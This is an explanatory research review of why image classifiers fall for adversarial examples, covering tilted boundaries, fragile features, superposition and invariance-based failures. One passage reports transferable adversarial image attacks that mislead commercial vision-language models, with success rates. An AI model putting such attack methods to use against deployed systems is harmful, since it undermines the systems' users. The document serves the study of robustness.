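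Adversarial noise seems to transfer between networks because they respond to the picture in similar ways, not because they encode it similarly. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), noise optimised on the raw picture transferred between image classifiers, but noise optimised on their internal representations did not. Two networks can compute the same function even if one's internal features are rotated relative to the other's. The same change to the picture then has the same effect on both, but the same change to their internal representations alters their features differently.

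Adversarial examples do not reliably transfer between models, however. For classifiers that detect faked images of people, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that success depended mainly on the pair of models, especially on whether they shared a basic network design or earlier training. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that the plain iterated method transferred only weakly between ordinary classifiers but much better between networks trained on adversarial examples, a practice called adversarial training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes similar results to such networks' greater reliance on the visible parts of objects, which means that a change that disrupts those parts affects many models at once. This fits the idea that transfer works through shared features, but those features need not be meaningless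 patterns.

### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin argued that the sum over many inputs explains less than it seems to. A larger picture adds more terms to the effect of a small change, but it also adds more terms to the original score. If the weights and pixels stay similar, both grow in proportion.

They tested this with a linear classifier that told threes from sevens, first on pictures of 28 × 28 pixels and then on versions enlarged to 200 × 200. To make it misread 99 per cent of the digits, they needed changes with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small pictures and 31 for the enlarged ones. Spread over all the pixels, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was no easier to fool when it had fifty times as many inputs.

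They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier is not fragile. The left half of every picture was random noise, and the right half was entirely black in one category and entirely white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its answer, one has to lighten the black half past grey, at which point people would change their answer too.

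These objections show that the worked example above assumes a small original score, which means that the pixels' contributions to it nearly cancel. If 150,528 weights of size 0.01 all matched the picture as neatly as in the black-and-white problem, the score would be around 750, and a shift of 5.9 would not matter. So a large number of inputs is not enough, and the weights must also point in a direction in which ordinary pictures differ very little.

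A further objection is less convincing because it compares different models on different data. Tanay and Griffin point out that the changes that fool linear classifiers on digits are plainly visible and resemble an average three minus an average seven, whereas those that fool deep networks on photographs are invisible and look like noise. Some of this contrast must come from the difference between digits and photographs, because when Szegedy and colleagues tested both kinds of model on digits, the changes needed were similar in size. Small non-linear networks needed 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel, and a linear classifier needed 0.062.

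### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that real pictures fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible inputs. A decision boundary has to cross this sheet in the right place to separate the categories, but training hardly constrains the angle at which it crosses. If the boundary lies almost flat along the sheet, it still separates the training pictures, but a small change to any picture can move it to the other side.

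Their mathematics for the linear case shows that this tilting can change very few answers. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in the direction that separates the categories and one millionth of that in a second direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees towards the second direction changes the answer for only 0.2 per cent of the pictures, so accuracy on a test set would barely change. But a picture that was 0.99 units from the boundary is now just 0.16 units away.

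Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, limits the tilt. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen its effect on linear classifiers of digits. A very strong penalty raised the change needed to fool the classifier from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, but it also raised the error rate on unaltered test digits from 7.4 to 20 per cent. Tanay and Griffin accept that an accurate classifier will have some fragility of this kind, but argue that proper use of weight decay avoids the rest. Their proof covers only flat boundaries, so the tilt is only an analogy for deep networks until someone measures their boundaries.

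### Measuring the boundary

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) started from 100 correctly classified test pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten categories. For each picture, they searched for the shortest change that reached the decision boundary, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on, up to 50 directions. They also sampled random directions between these.

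The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly with each added direction. For an ordinarily trained network, the changes became visible only after the fiftieth direction. This is strong evidence against isolated pockets, because the boundary lies close to a picture throughout a large, continuous region of possible changes. It also supports the linear explanation, which implies that any change sufficiently aligned with the gradient will flip the answer. However, the boundary curved, and it curved more near adversarial examples than between ordinary test pictures. How a network was trained affected the boundary's distance and curvature more than the network's design did.

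The most far-reaching geometric result of 2026 comes from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They considered all the inputs that a network assigns to a category with more than 90 per cent confidence and asked how many dimensions this set spans. To sample it, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the confidence in the category until it passed 90 per cent. They then calculated the participation ratio,

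(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of inputs and each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

The ratio was about 10 for real CIFAR-10 pictures of one category, but about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the inputs that a standard network confidently assigned to that category. For a standard ImageNet network, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528. The results were similar for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The set of inputs that CLIP matched to a string of random letters was as large as the set it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

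Salvatore and colleagues used a simplified model to show why this matters. If the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions and an effective radius R, its average squared distance from a random picture is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance, because that is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. With D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 for a set of few dimensions and about 50 for one that extends in all of them. The squared distance between two random pictures is 512. A category whose set spans nearly every dimension is therefore close to every picture, including pictures of other things.

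The theory predicts that networks with smaller sets are harder to fool, and this held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. Even the most robust network had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the value of 10 for real pictures. In the few cases with the lowest ratios, some samples that started as noise turned into recognisable horses and dogs.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks that the number of dimensions causes the fragility, because the two measurements are not independent. The search starts from noise that varies equally in every dimension, and a slight adjustment is enough to bring a fragile network to 90 per cent confidence. The adjusted samples keep almost all the spread of the original noise, so moving them only a short distance produces a high participation ratio by itself. It is still striking that confident answers lie so close to noise.

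### How exposed current models are

For ordinary image classifiers, little has changed since 2013. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classified 94.78 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, but none when each colour value could change by up to 8/255. Researchers call the second figure robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a network still classifies correctly after they have used a set of strong search methods to try to fool it. The measured figure is an upper limit because a better method could lower it.

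Adversarial training makes classifiers more robust but less accurate on unaltered pictures. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the ImageNet classifiers built to resist changes of up to 4/255 have robust accuracies of 26 to 64 per cent. On unaltered pictures they reach 50 to 84 per cent, compared with 93.58 per cent for the best ordinary model. Measured robustness also depends on the search method. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one such network had an accuracy of 48.4 per cent against the iterated method with 100 steps and 42.4 per cent against AutoAttack, a standard combination of several methods.

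Vision-language models, which answer in text about a picture, can be attacked through the part that converts the picture into numbers. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) explains that many of these models use a component trained like CLIP and may inherit its weaknesses. Outsiders cannot calculate gradients for a commercial model, but they can use public models to design a change to the picture and rely on it transferring, which means that it fools the commercial model too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that attacks made with standard methods on public CLIP models transferred reliably to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2.

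Small changes can also fool newer models. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, altered pictures to make a model respond as if it saw a different, chosen picture. They succeeded in 97 per cent of cases with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 61 per cent with GPT-6.1 Sol and 60 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 85, 40 and 40 per cent for the best earlier method. Causing a chosen error is harder than causing any error, so these rates probably understate how often the pictures misled the models. The rates apply only to deliberately designed changes and don't measure how often such errors occur in normal use.

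*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples of such errors. GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used through their ordinary web pages, all described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the models make such errors.

Some evidence suggests that models improve between generations. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used an older public model to alter both pictures and their captions, then asked other models whether the two matched. The small versions of GPT-5 resisted these changes better than the small versions of GPT-4.1. But Zhao and colleagues' gains on unchanged models show that resistance to one fixed method may not last.

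## How features are stored inside a network and why that leaves it exposed

The geometric explanations describe where a decision boundary lies and how it curves. They don't explain what a network detects in a picture when an invisible change flips its answer, or how it stores what it detects.

### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many adversarial examples exploit real regularities in the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the category well, and training rewards a network for using them just as it does for using ears or tails. In *Malevolent Machine Learning* (Communications of the ACM), Ilyas gives the example of a floppy ear, which still indicates a dog after every pixel has changed slightly. Small changes can more easily erase a faint pattern or replace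 it with that of another category.

Ilyas and colleagues define these features for two categories, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that the average of y · f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero after someone makes the most damaging allowed change to every picture. A useful feature is fragile if such changes make the average negative.

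A small example shows why a classifier would rely on a fragile feature. Suppose each picture is described by two numbers, A and B. A averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. B averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Either number alone identifies about 84 per cent of the animals. If the two vary independently, the best classifier uses both and gets about 92 per cent right. It adds A to ten times B, because the differences in B are ten times smaller. A typical cat then scores 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, and lowering B by just 0.2 brings the score to zero, the boundary between cat and dog. If the classifier used only A, reaching the boundary would take a change of 1, so adding B raises accuracy by eight points but makes the classifier about five times easier to fool.

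### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on pictures whose labels look wrong to people. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, they chose a new category and searched for a small change that made a standard network give that answer. They then labelled the altered picture with the new category, so a picture that people would still call a dog might carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. They did the same with a restricted version of ImageNet.

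| Training pictures | Right on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Right on ordinary pictures from restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with each new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the new category fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the changes were meaningless noise, a network trained on dogs labelled "cat" could not learn to recognise real cats. The last row is the strongest evidence that the changes are not noise, although its figures are the lowest. In that version, every picture of a given animal received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible animal would have repeated that label on ordinary pictures and scored close to zero.

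In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed fragile features from the training data. They started with an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented it, in its second-to-last layer, almost as it represented a chosen training picture. They gave the adjusted picture the chosen picture's label. Ordinary training on such pictures produced a network that was accurate and fairly resistant to small changes in its input. When they used a standard network to make the pictures, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. So the same training procedure can produce a fragile or a more robust network, depending on which features the data contain.

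The idea also explains transfer, because networks that learn from similar data should pick up similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled pictures made with one network. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by changes made to fool that network.

### Leaks and plain bugs

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured a weakness in the result with random labels. Suppose a robust feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels remove any link between this feature and the label, but the search for an adversarial change may shift the feature by 0.1 towards the new label. This shift, called a leak, restores a faint link that a network can learn. Goh trained a linear model on ten robust features of the randomly relabelled pictures, and it classified 23.5 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures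 correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. This is a lower limit on the leak, since a more complex model might extract more. On the pictures with fixed wrong labels, the same method scored 6.81 per cent, so Goh found no leak there and accepted that fragile features probably explain most of that result.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, kept giving the right answer. The changes fooled the chosen network 98.6 per cent of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, against 52.1 per cent for the usual iterated method. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with these changes. The new network got only 2.5 per cent of ordinary pictures right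 and gave the shifted label on 75.9 per cent, which means it had learned from the visible object and gained nothing useful from the changes.

Even with the usual search, Nakkiran's version gave weaker results than the original. When the change to each colour value was limited, the new network gave the correct label for 23.7 per cent of ordinary pictures and the shifted label for 40.4 per cent. When the Euclidean length of the whole change was limited instead, it gave the correct label slightly more often than the shifted one, at 33.2 per cent against 27.3. Networks can learn from fragile features, but how strongly they prefer them depends on how the changes are made.

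Nakkiran also constructed a task that has no fragile features by any reasonable definition. Each picture was all black or all white with a little noise, and one in ten training labels was wrong. A classifier could in principle resist changes of up to 0.9 to each pixel value, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. One network was trained until it fitted 99.9 per cent of 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the fragility here came from memorising the wrong labels.

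Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. As long as some do, fixing the bugs in a network will not remove the problem. They also noted that Nakkiran's changes did not transfer to other networks and that a new network learned nothing from them, as their explanation of transfer predicts.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later questioned whether fragile features are really useful, given that researchers had extracted them from networks trained on labelled data. A pattern that helps to predict one set of labels might have little value for any other task. Oscar Deniz, quoted by Communications of the ACM, blames current forms of machine learning rather than the data. The two explanations are compatible, since a faint pattern in the data does harm only if a training method gives it a large weight.

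### More features than there is room for

A network also has to store the features it detects. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, one per unit, and interpretability researchers often model this list as a sum of directions. Each direction represents a feature and is multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. Later layers can read a feature by measuring how far the list extends along its direction.

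A layer with 512 units can hold only 512 directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) points out that ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet categories from 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 pieces of text using 4,096 numbers.

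Overlap causes interference. If v₁, v₂ and so on are directions of length 1, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the strengths of the features, then the reading for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i,

where vⱼ · vᵢ is the overlap between two directions. On most ordinary inputs, few features are present at once, so the sum stays small. A network can also subtract a constant, called a bias, from each reading and treat anything below zero as absent.

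Suppose a target feature is absent, and 50 other features each overlap it by 0.1. If one of them is active at a strength of 0.05, it adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the target's reading, which a bias of −0.1 cancels. If all 50 are active at 0.05, they add 50 × 0.005 = 0.25, and the network registers the target at a strength of 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15. Activating only the target at 0.05 would have no effect, because the bias would cancel it.

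The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with overlaps in place of weights. The overlaps may also explain why the harmful changes look like noise, since the 50 features may have nothing in common except that they overlap the target. Each layer can add more interference, because its input includes features that the previous layer registered by mistake.

The calculation assumes that features are straight directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that networks do not represent every feature this way, and lists exceptions such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Features with other shapes could still interfere with each other, but simply adding up their overlaps would not describe how.

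### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then try to reconstruct all 100. The output is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where x lists the strengths of the features, W holds their directions, b holds the biases, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Off the diagonal, the entries of WᵀW are the overlaps, so in these networks Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition directly.

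Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition through the data. When all 100 features are present in every example, overlaps cause constant errors, and the network performs better if it stores only a few features cleanly. When each feature is usually absent, overlaps rarely matter, and the network stores more features. They trained 30 networks on data in which the chance that a feature was present ranged from 100 to 10 per cent, then searched for the most damaging input change one-tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to disrupt.

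The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the network stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. This is probably because each feature then overlaps strongly with only one other, so a search for inputs that fool the network cannot add up many small contributions.

Changing how often features appear also changes the data, so this experiment alone could not isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore kept the data the same and changed robustness, by training new networks on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. These networks stored fewer features per unit. In the pair they examined closely, features overlapped about half as much on average in the robust network as in the ordinary one. But robust networks were often harder to disrupt than their amount of superposition would predict, so which features overlap also seems to matter.

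Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of features. Heavy superposition should make the activations harder to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet-18 trained against adversarial changes of different sizes. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately.

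Gorton and Lewis could think of only one reason why robustness would make activations easier to rebuild, which is that the features overlap less. But the activations of robust networks may instead vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild even if the features overlapped just as much.

The autoencoders also let them count active features. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary picture activated 126 features on average, a picture altered by the one-step method activated 128, and a picture altered by the iterated method activated 351. The increase to 351 fits the idea that a strong search activates many features at once, though an autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures may also need more features to describe any unusual input.

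Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that no one can yet vary superposition directly in a real network and see whether robustness changes as a result. Their work on ResNet-18 shows that training for robustness changes something that probably reflects superposition, but not how much of the network's fragility superposition causes.

### Predicting the harmful change

In work that first appeared in October 2025, Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps to predict which change would fool a network. In their artificial task, each input contains pieces of evidence for several categories, and the right answer is the category with the largest total. They could therefore recalculate the right answer after any change and be certain whether the network was wrong. The network had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer units than there were categories.

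For a change δ of limited length that turns category j into category k, they proved that the best choice is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where Wₑ turns inputs into the compressed layer's activations, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions along which the network reads the two categories. Each input value should change in proportion to how far its own direction points from j towards k. The changes found by the iterated method matched this prediction closely. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for 6 categories in 2 units and 0.92 for 90 categories in 30. When there were as many units as categories, the network gave every category its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempts to fool it all failed.

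To test whether this held for photographs, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers just before the category scores. When they altered an image to make one network classify a truck as a car, the score for "horse" also fell and the score for "ship" rose, though neither change was intended. The overlaps between categories largely predicted these side effects. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had 2 units and 0.16 when it had 10, which is enough for all ten categories.

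Stronger weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that standard penalties of this kind may create weaknesses, whereas Tanay and Griffin recommended weight decay as a cure for tilted boundaries. The correlation does not settle this disagreement, because it measures how well overlaps predict the form of a harmful change, not how small the change can be.

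Both studies found that toy networks became easier to fool as they packed in more features, and that the input changes that fooled them exploited the overlaps between features. Gorton and Lewis think superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples, while Stevinson and colleagues expect it to be the main cause in networks with too little room for their features and to matter less in others.

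The second position fits the older evidence better, because the linear classifier that Szegedy and colleagues tested was about as easy to fool as their small networks. That classifier computes its ten scores directly from the pixels and has no hidden layer in which to pack features, so adversarial examples can occur without superposition.

### Missing parts and broken concepts

Even a network with ample room might store the wrong things. In *Are There Deep Reasons Underlying the Pathologies of Today's Deep Learning Algorithms?*, Goertzel (2015) hypothesised that adversarial examples and fooling images both result from limitations in what networks represent internally. He suggested building networks whose internal states match an "image grammar", which breaks a picture into parts and relations as a grammar does a sentence. It would describe a face as eyes, a nose and a mouth in a certain arrangement.

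A network like this should find no arrangement of parts in coloured static, and changing each pixel slightly should not turn an eye into something else. Networks keep their answers when an object's overall shape is broken up, which fits the diagnosis. But the remedy depends on recognising the parts reliably, because if the network that detects eyes is easy to fool, a grammar built on its output will inherit the errors.

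Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a way to look at a network's whole internal organisation. They used small networks that each draw a single picture. The network takes a pixel's position and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every position produces the picture. Each hidden unit also has a value at every position, so an image can show its entire behaviour.

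One of these networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Its hidden units are mostly symmetrical, and different units correspond to features such as the eyes or the mouth. Changing a single weight can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout, started it with random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. Its picture was practically identical to the original, but its hidden units formed an irregular patchwork, and changing single weights distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

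Kumar and colleagues call this patchwork a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of the skull, through several separate mechanisms. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. To check whether a different choice of axes would reveal order hidden in combinations of units, they repeated the analysis with other axes and still found disorder.

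In this experiment, the trained network draws every pixel correctly and the damage comes from altering its weights, not its input, so the result is not direct evidence about adversarial examples. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to cause wrong answers mainly where training data are sparse, because a rule learned for one region may not apply in the next. They report an early hint of this in the language model GPT-3, released in 2020, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this error, perhaps because its knowledge had become more unified, or perhaps only because its training covered more cases.

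Gradient descent does not always produce such disorder. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences that combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The networks' activations settled into about 10 dimensions, with each process represented along its own directions, perpendicular to those of the others. Larger networks, which had room for all the combinations, gave similar results. When the processes were not fully independent, the networks still separated them early in training, though this made them somewhat less accurate.

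These data were designed to have a clean hidden structure, while a network that draws a skull from pixel positions has much less guidance. Photographs probably lie in between, so we can't infer from either experiment how orderly an image classifier is.

Training can also encourage order directly. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) rewarded a network for activations that a second network, trained to compress and rebuild them, could easily rebuild. With this reward, networks that drew a butterfly developed more regular hidden units. The method also helped a transformer learn division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. Transformers often memorise the training examples of such a task long before they can solve new ones. With the extra reward, the typical network reached 99 per cent accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the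 steps needed with weight decay alone.

### One picture with another's representation

An adversarial change can alter much more than the final answer. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source picture and an unrelated guide picture, and searched for

the picture I that minimises ‖φ(I) − φ(guide)‖², with no colour value more than 10/255 from the source,

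where φ gives the activations of a chosen hidden layer. The result looks like the source to people, with no visible trace of the guide. The search makes no use of labels. Yet in 95 of 100 random pairs the network gave the altered picture the guide's label, and it never gave the source's.

The activations also looked normal. Sabour and colleagues compared each altered picture with ordinary training pictures of the guide's category. In 71 per cent of pairs, the altered picture and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in the hidden layer. Adversarial examples made by searching for a wrong label did not fit in among ordinary pictures in this way. The 351 active features that Gorton and Lewis counted may therefore be typical of that kind of adversarial example, but not of every kind.

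The linear explanation seems to fit this case poorly. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source, the search never reduced the activations' distance to the guide below 80 per cent of the original. On the full network, the search could cut that distance to half or less, even in an early layer. But matching thousands of activations at once is a much stricter test than changing the network's answer.

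Training made little difference. In the second-to-last layer, the search reduced the distance to 12 per cent of the original both in the trained network and in one with random, mutually perpendicular weights, and to 26 per cent in one with ordinary random weights. The method often failed on handwritten digits and other small pictures, so network design may not be the only factor. But a random network has learned no useful features, fragile or otherwise, and a search can still make it represent one picture almost as it represents another.

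### How far the explanations compete

Fragile features and superposition are compatible explanations, because the first concerns what the data contain and the second concerns how a network stores it. Stevinson and colleagues connect the two by arguing that the same feature can be robust if its direction is perpendicular to those that decide the answer, and fragile if it overlaps them. The two explanations differ on whether giving a network more room would help. If the weakness comes from the data, a network with far more room would still learn the faint patterns and be easy to fool. If it comes from crowding, extra room should help if the network uses it to separate its features.

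The relabelling experiment is consistent with both explanations. Ilyas and colleagues take it as evidence that adversarial changes contain faint patterns from the new category. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the changes activate combinations of useful features that interfere with each other, and that a new network learns from these combinations. Their explanation requires the new network to have similar overlaps, since otherwise the combinations would not have the same effect on it. Different network designs learned from the same relabelled pictures, which fits more easily with the explanation based on patterns in the data, although correlations in the data can also lead separate networks to similar overlaps.

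Goertzel's hypothesis is broader because it also covers fooling images. Salvatore and colleagues found confident answers close to almost any input, whether noise or photograph, which gives the hypothesis some support. But a poor representation could be crowded, fractured or built on faint patterns, so the hypothesis is hard to refute because it fits almost any of the more specific explanations.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition is probably a consequence of fractured and entangled circuitry. If so, making a network's representations more regular should also reduce interference. The weight decay results may complicate this, because squeezing activations into fewer dimensions made overlaps more important. Sheppard and colleagues' method may also squeeze activations into fewer dimensions, but a network that stores each regularity only once might need fewer of them. Comparing how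 easily adversarial changes fool classifiers trained with and without this method would show which effect is stronger.

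## Changes of meaning that the network does not notice

Sabour and colleagues replaced a network's representation of a picture while keeping the picture's appearance. Jacobsen and colleagues did the reverse, changing what a picture showed while keeping the network's output exactly the same. No layer of their network discards information, so the network can also run backwards. It turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers, of which 1,000 are the scores for the ImageNet categories and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second picture but received the first picture's probabilities for all 1,000 categories.

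The network was about as accurate as VGG-19, and a search by gradient descent produced the same failure in an ordinary network. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the failure to the cross-entropy loss, which does little to make a network learn more features once some predict the label, as with the cows on grass.

### Two definitions

Without a limit on the size of the change, such failures are trivial to find. If a network misclassifies some 3 as an 8, replacing a correctly classified 8 with that 3 leaves the network's answer the same. Tramèr and colleagues therefore considered only changes up to a size ε, the radius. They defined two failures, using f for the classifier, O for a competent labeller, x for a picture that f classifies correctly and x* for the altered picture.

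| | Adversarial example | Invariance-based adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε | ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε |
| Classifier's answer | Changes: f(x*) ≠ f(x) | Stays the same: f(x*) = f(x) |
| Labeller's answer | Assumed to stay the same: O(x*) = O(x) | Changes to another category: O(x*) ≠ O(x) |

A robustness test counts every changed answer within a set radius of the original input as an error, which is fair only if no change that small alters the correct label. In one example, changing 20 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 3 makes people read it as a 5, but a network that ignores changes of that size still answers 3.

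### Why a single radius fails

A change with a Euclidean length of 19 turned the goldfinch into a pineapple. Suppose that no shorter change alters the image's true category, and that noise of length 20 leaves the bird recognisable. If training makes the network's answer constant within a radius of 18 around the original image, the network can still misread the noisy bird. If the radius grows to 20 to cover the noise, the network must also call the pineapple a goldfinch.

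The same conflict arises whenever a given picture is closer to some picture of another category than to some picture of its own. A perfect classifier would label both the noisy bird and the pineapple correctly, so the conflict comes from using a fixed radius, not from the categories.

A distance measure that fully matched the labeller would remove the conflict, but it would also amount to a perfect classifier, since one labelled example per category would be enough to label any picture correctly. Tramèr and colleagues also proved the converse, that a perfect classifier provides such a distance measure. The distance between two pictures is 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise.

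*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) points out that a classifier that gives the same answer for every input has no adversarial examples, though it misses every change of category. A less extreme case is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel with a value above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. This step removes most small changes, which makes the classifier very robust. But it also removes a grey stroke with a value of 0.4 on a black background, even if that stroke turns a 1 into a 4.

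Ignoring part of the input can cause both failures. In another of their examples, points lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a classifier labels each point "inner" or "outer". It computes the point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates. Changing only the other 10 can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its label. Shrinking the 490 coordinates of an outer point while enlarging the other 10 can keep it on the outer sphere but change its label to "inner".

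### The experiment with altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which networks could resist fairly large changes. To alter an 8 by changing few pixels, a program took training digits with other labels and slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized them. It picked the version closest to the 8, marked the pixels where the two differed strongly, and grouped those pixels into clusters. It then tried copying each combination of clusters from that version into the 8. A generative model of digits helped select the most convincing result.

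When changes were limited to ε per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program moved each pixel's value towards that of a digit from another category, up to the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A digit counted as changed if at least 70 per cent of them gave it the same new label.

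| Limit on the change | Made by | Digits that changed category for people |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (about 26 on average) | Program | 55% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% |

The large gap at 0.4 suggests that the program missed many possible changes of category, so its figure of 37 per cent is a poor measure of how stable the digits are.

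The program did not use the classifiers under test, so the altered digits did not target any one of them. For digits whose category had been changed by altering a few pixels, an ordinary network's labels matched people's 80 per cent of the time. The labels of the three models that best resisted changes to a few pixels matched people's only 27, 38 and 47 per cent of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against adversarial examples of increasing radius. The larger the radius, the less often the network's labels for the altered digits matched people's, and even training at radii below 0.1 produced fewer matches than no adversarial training.

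They also tested a network with a certificate, a mathematical proof that its answer stays the same for every change up to a given size. For 87 per cent of the test digits, the network's answer was correct and provably constant for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that the program had altered at that limit, the network gave the original label 96 per cent of the time and agreed with people only about 60 per cent of the time (the paper gives both 60 and 63). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time.

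A network that never changed its answer would score almost exactly these figures. People relabelled 37 per cent of the program's digits and 88 per cent of the hand-altered ones, so such a network would agree with them on the remaining 63 and 12 per cent. The network's answers stayed constant within 0.4, as the proof correctly guaranteed, but it was a mistake to treat that constancy as desirable.

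### Features that are too robust

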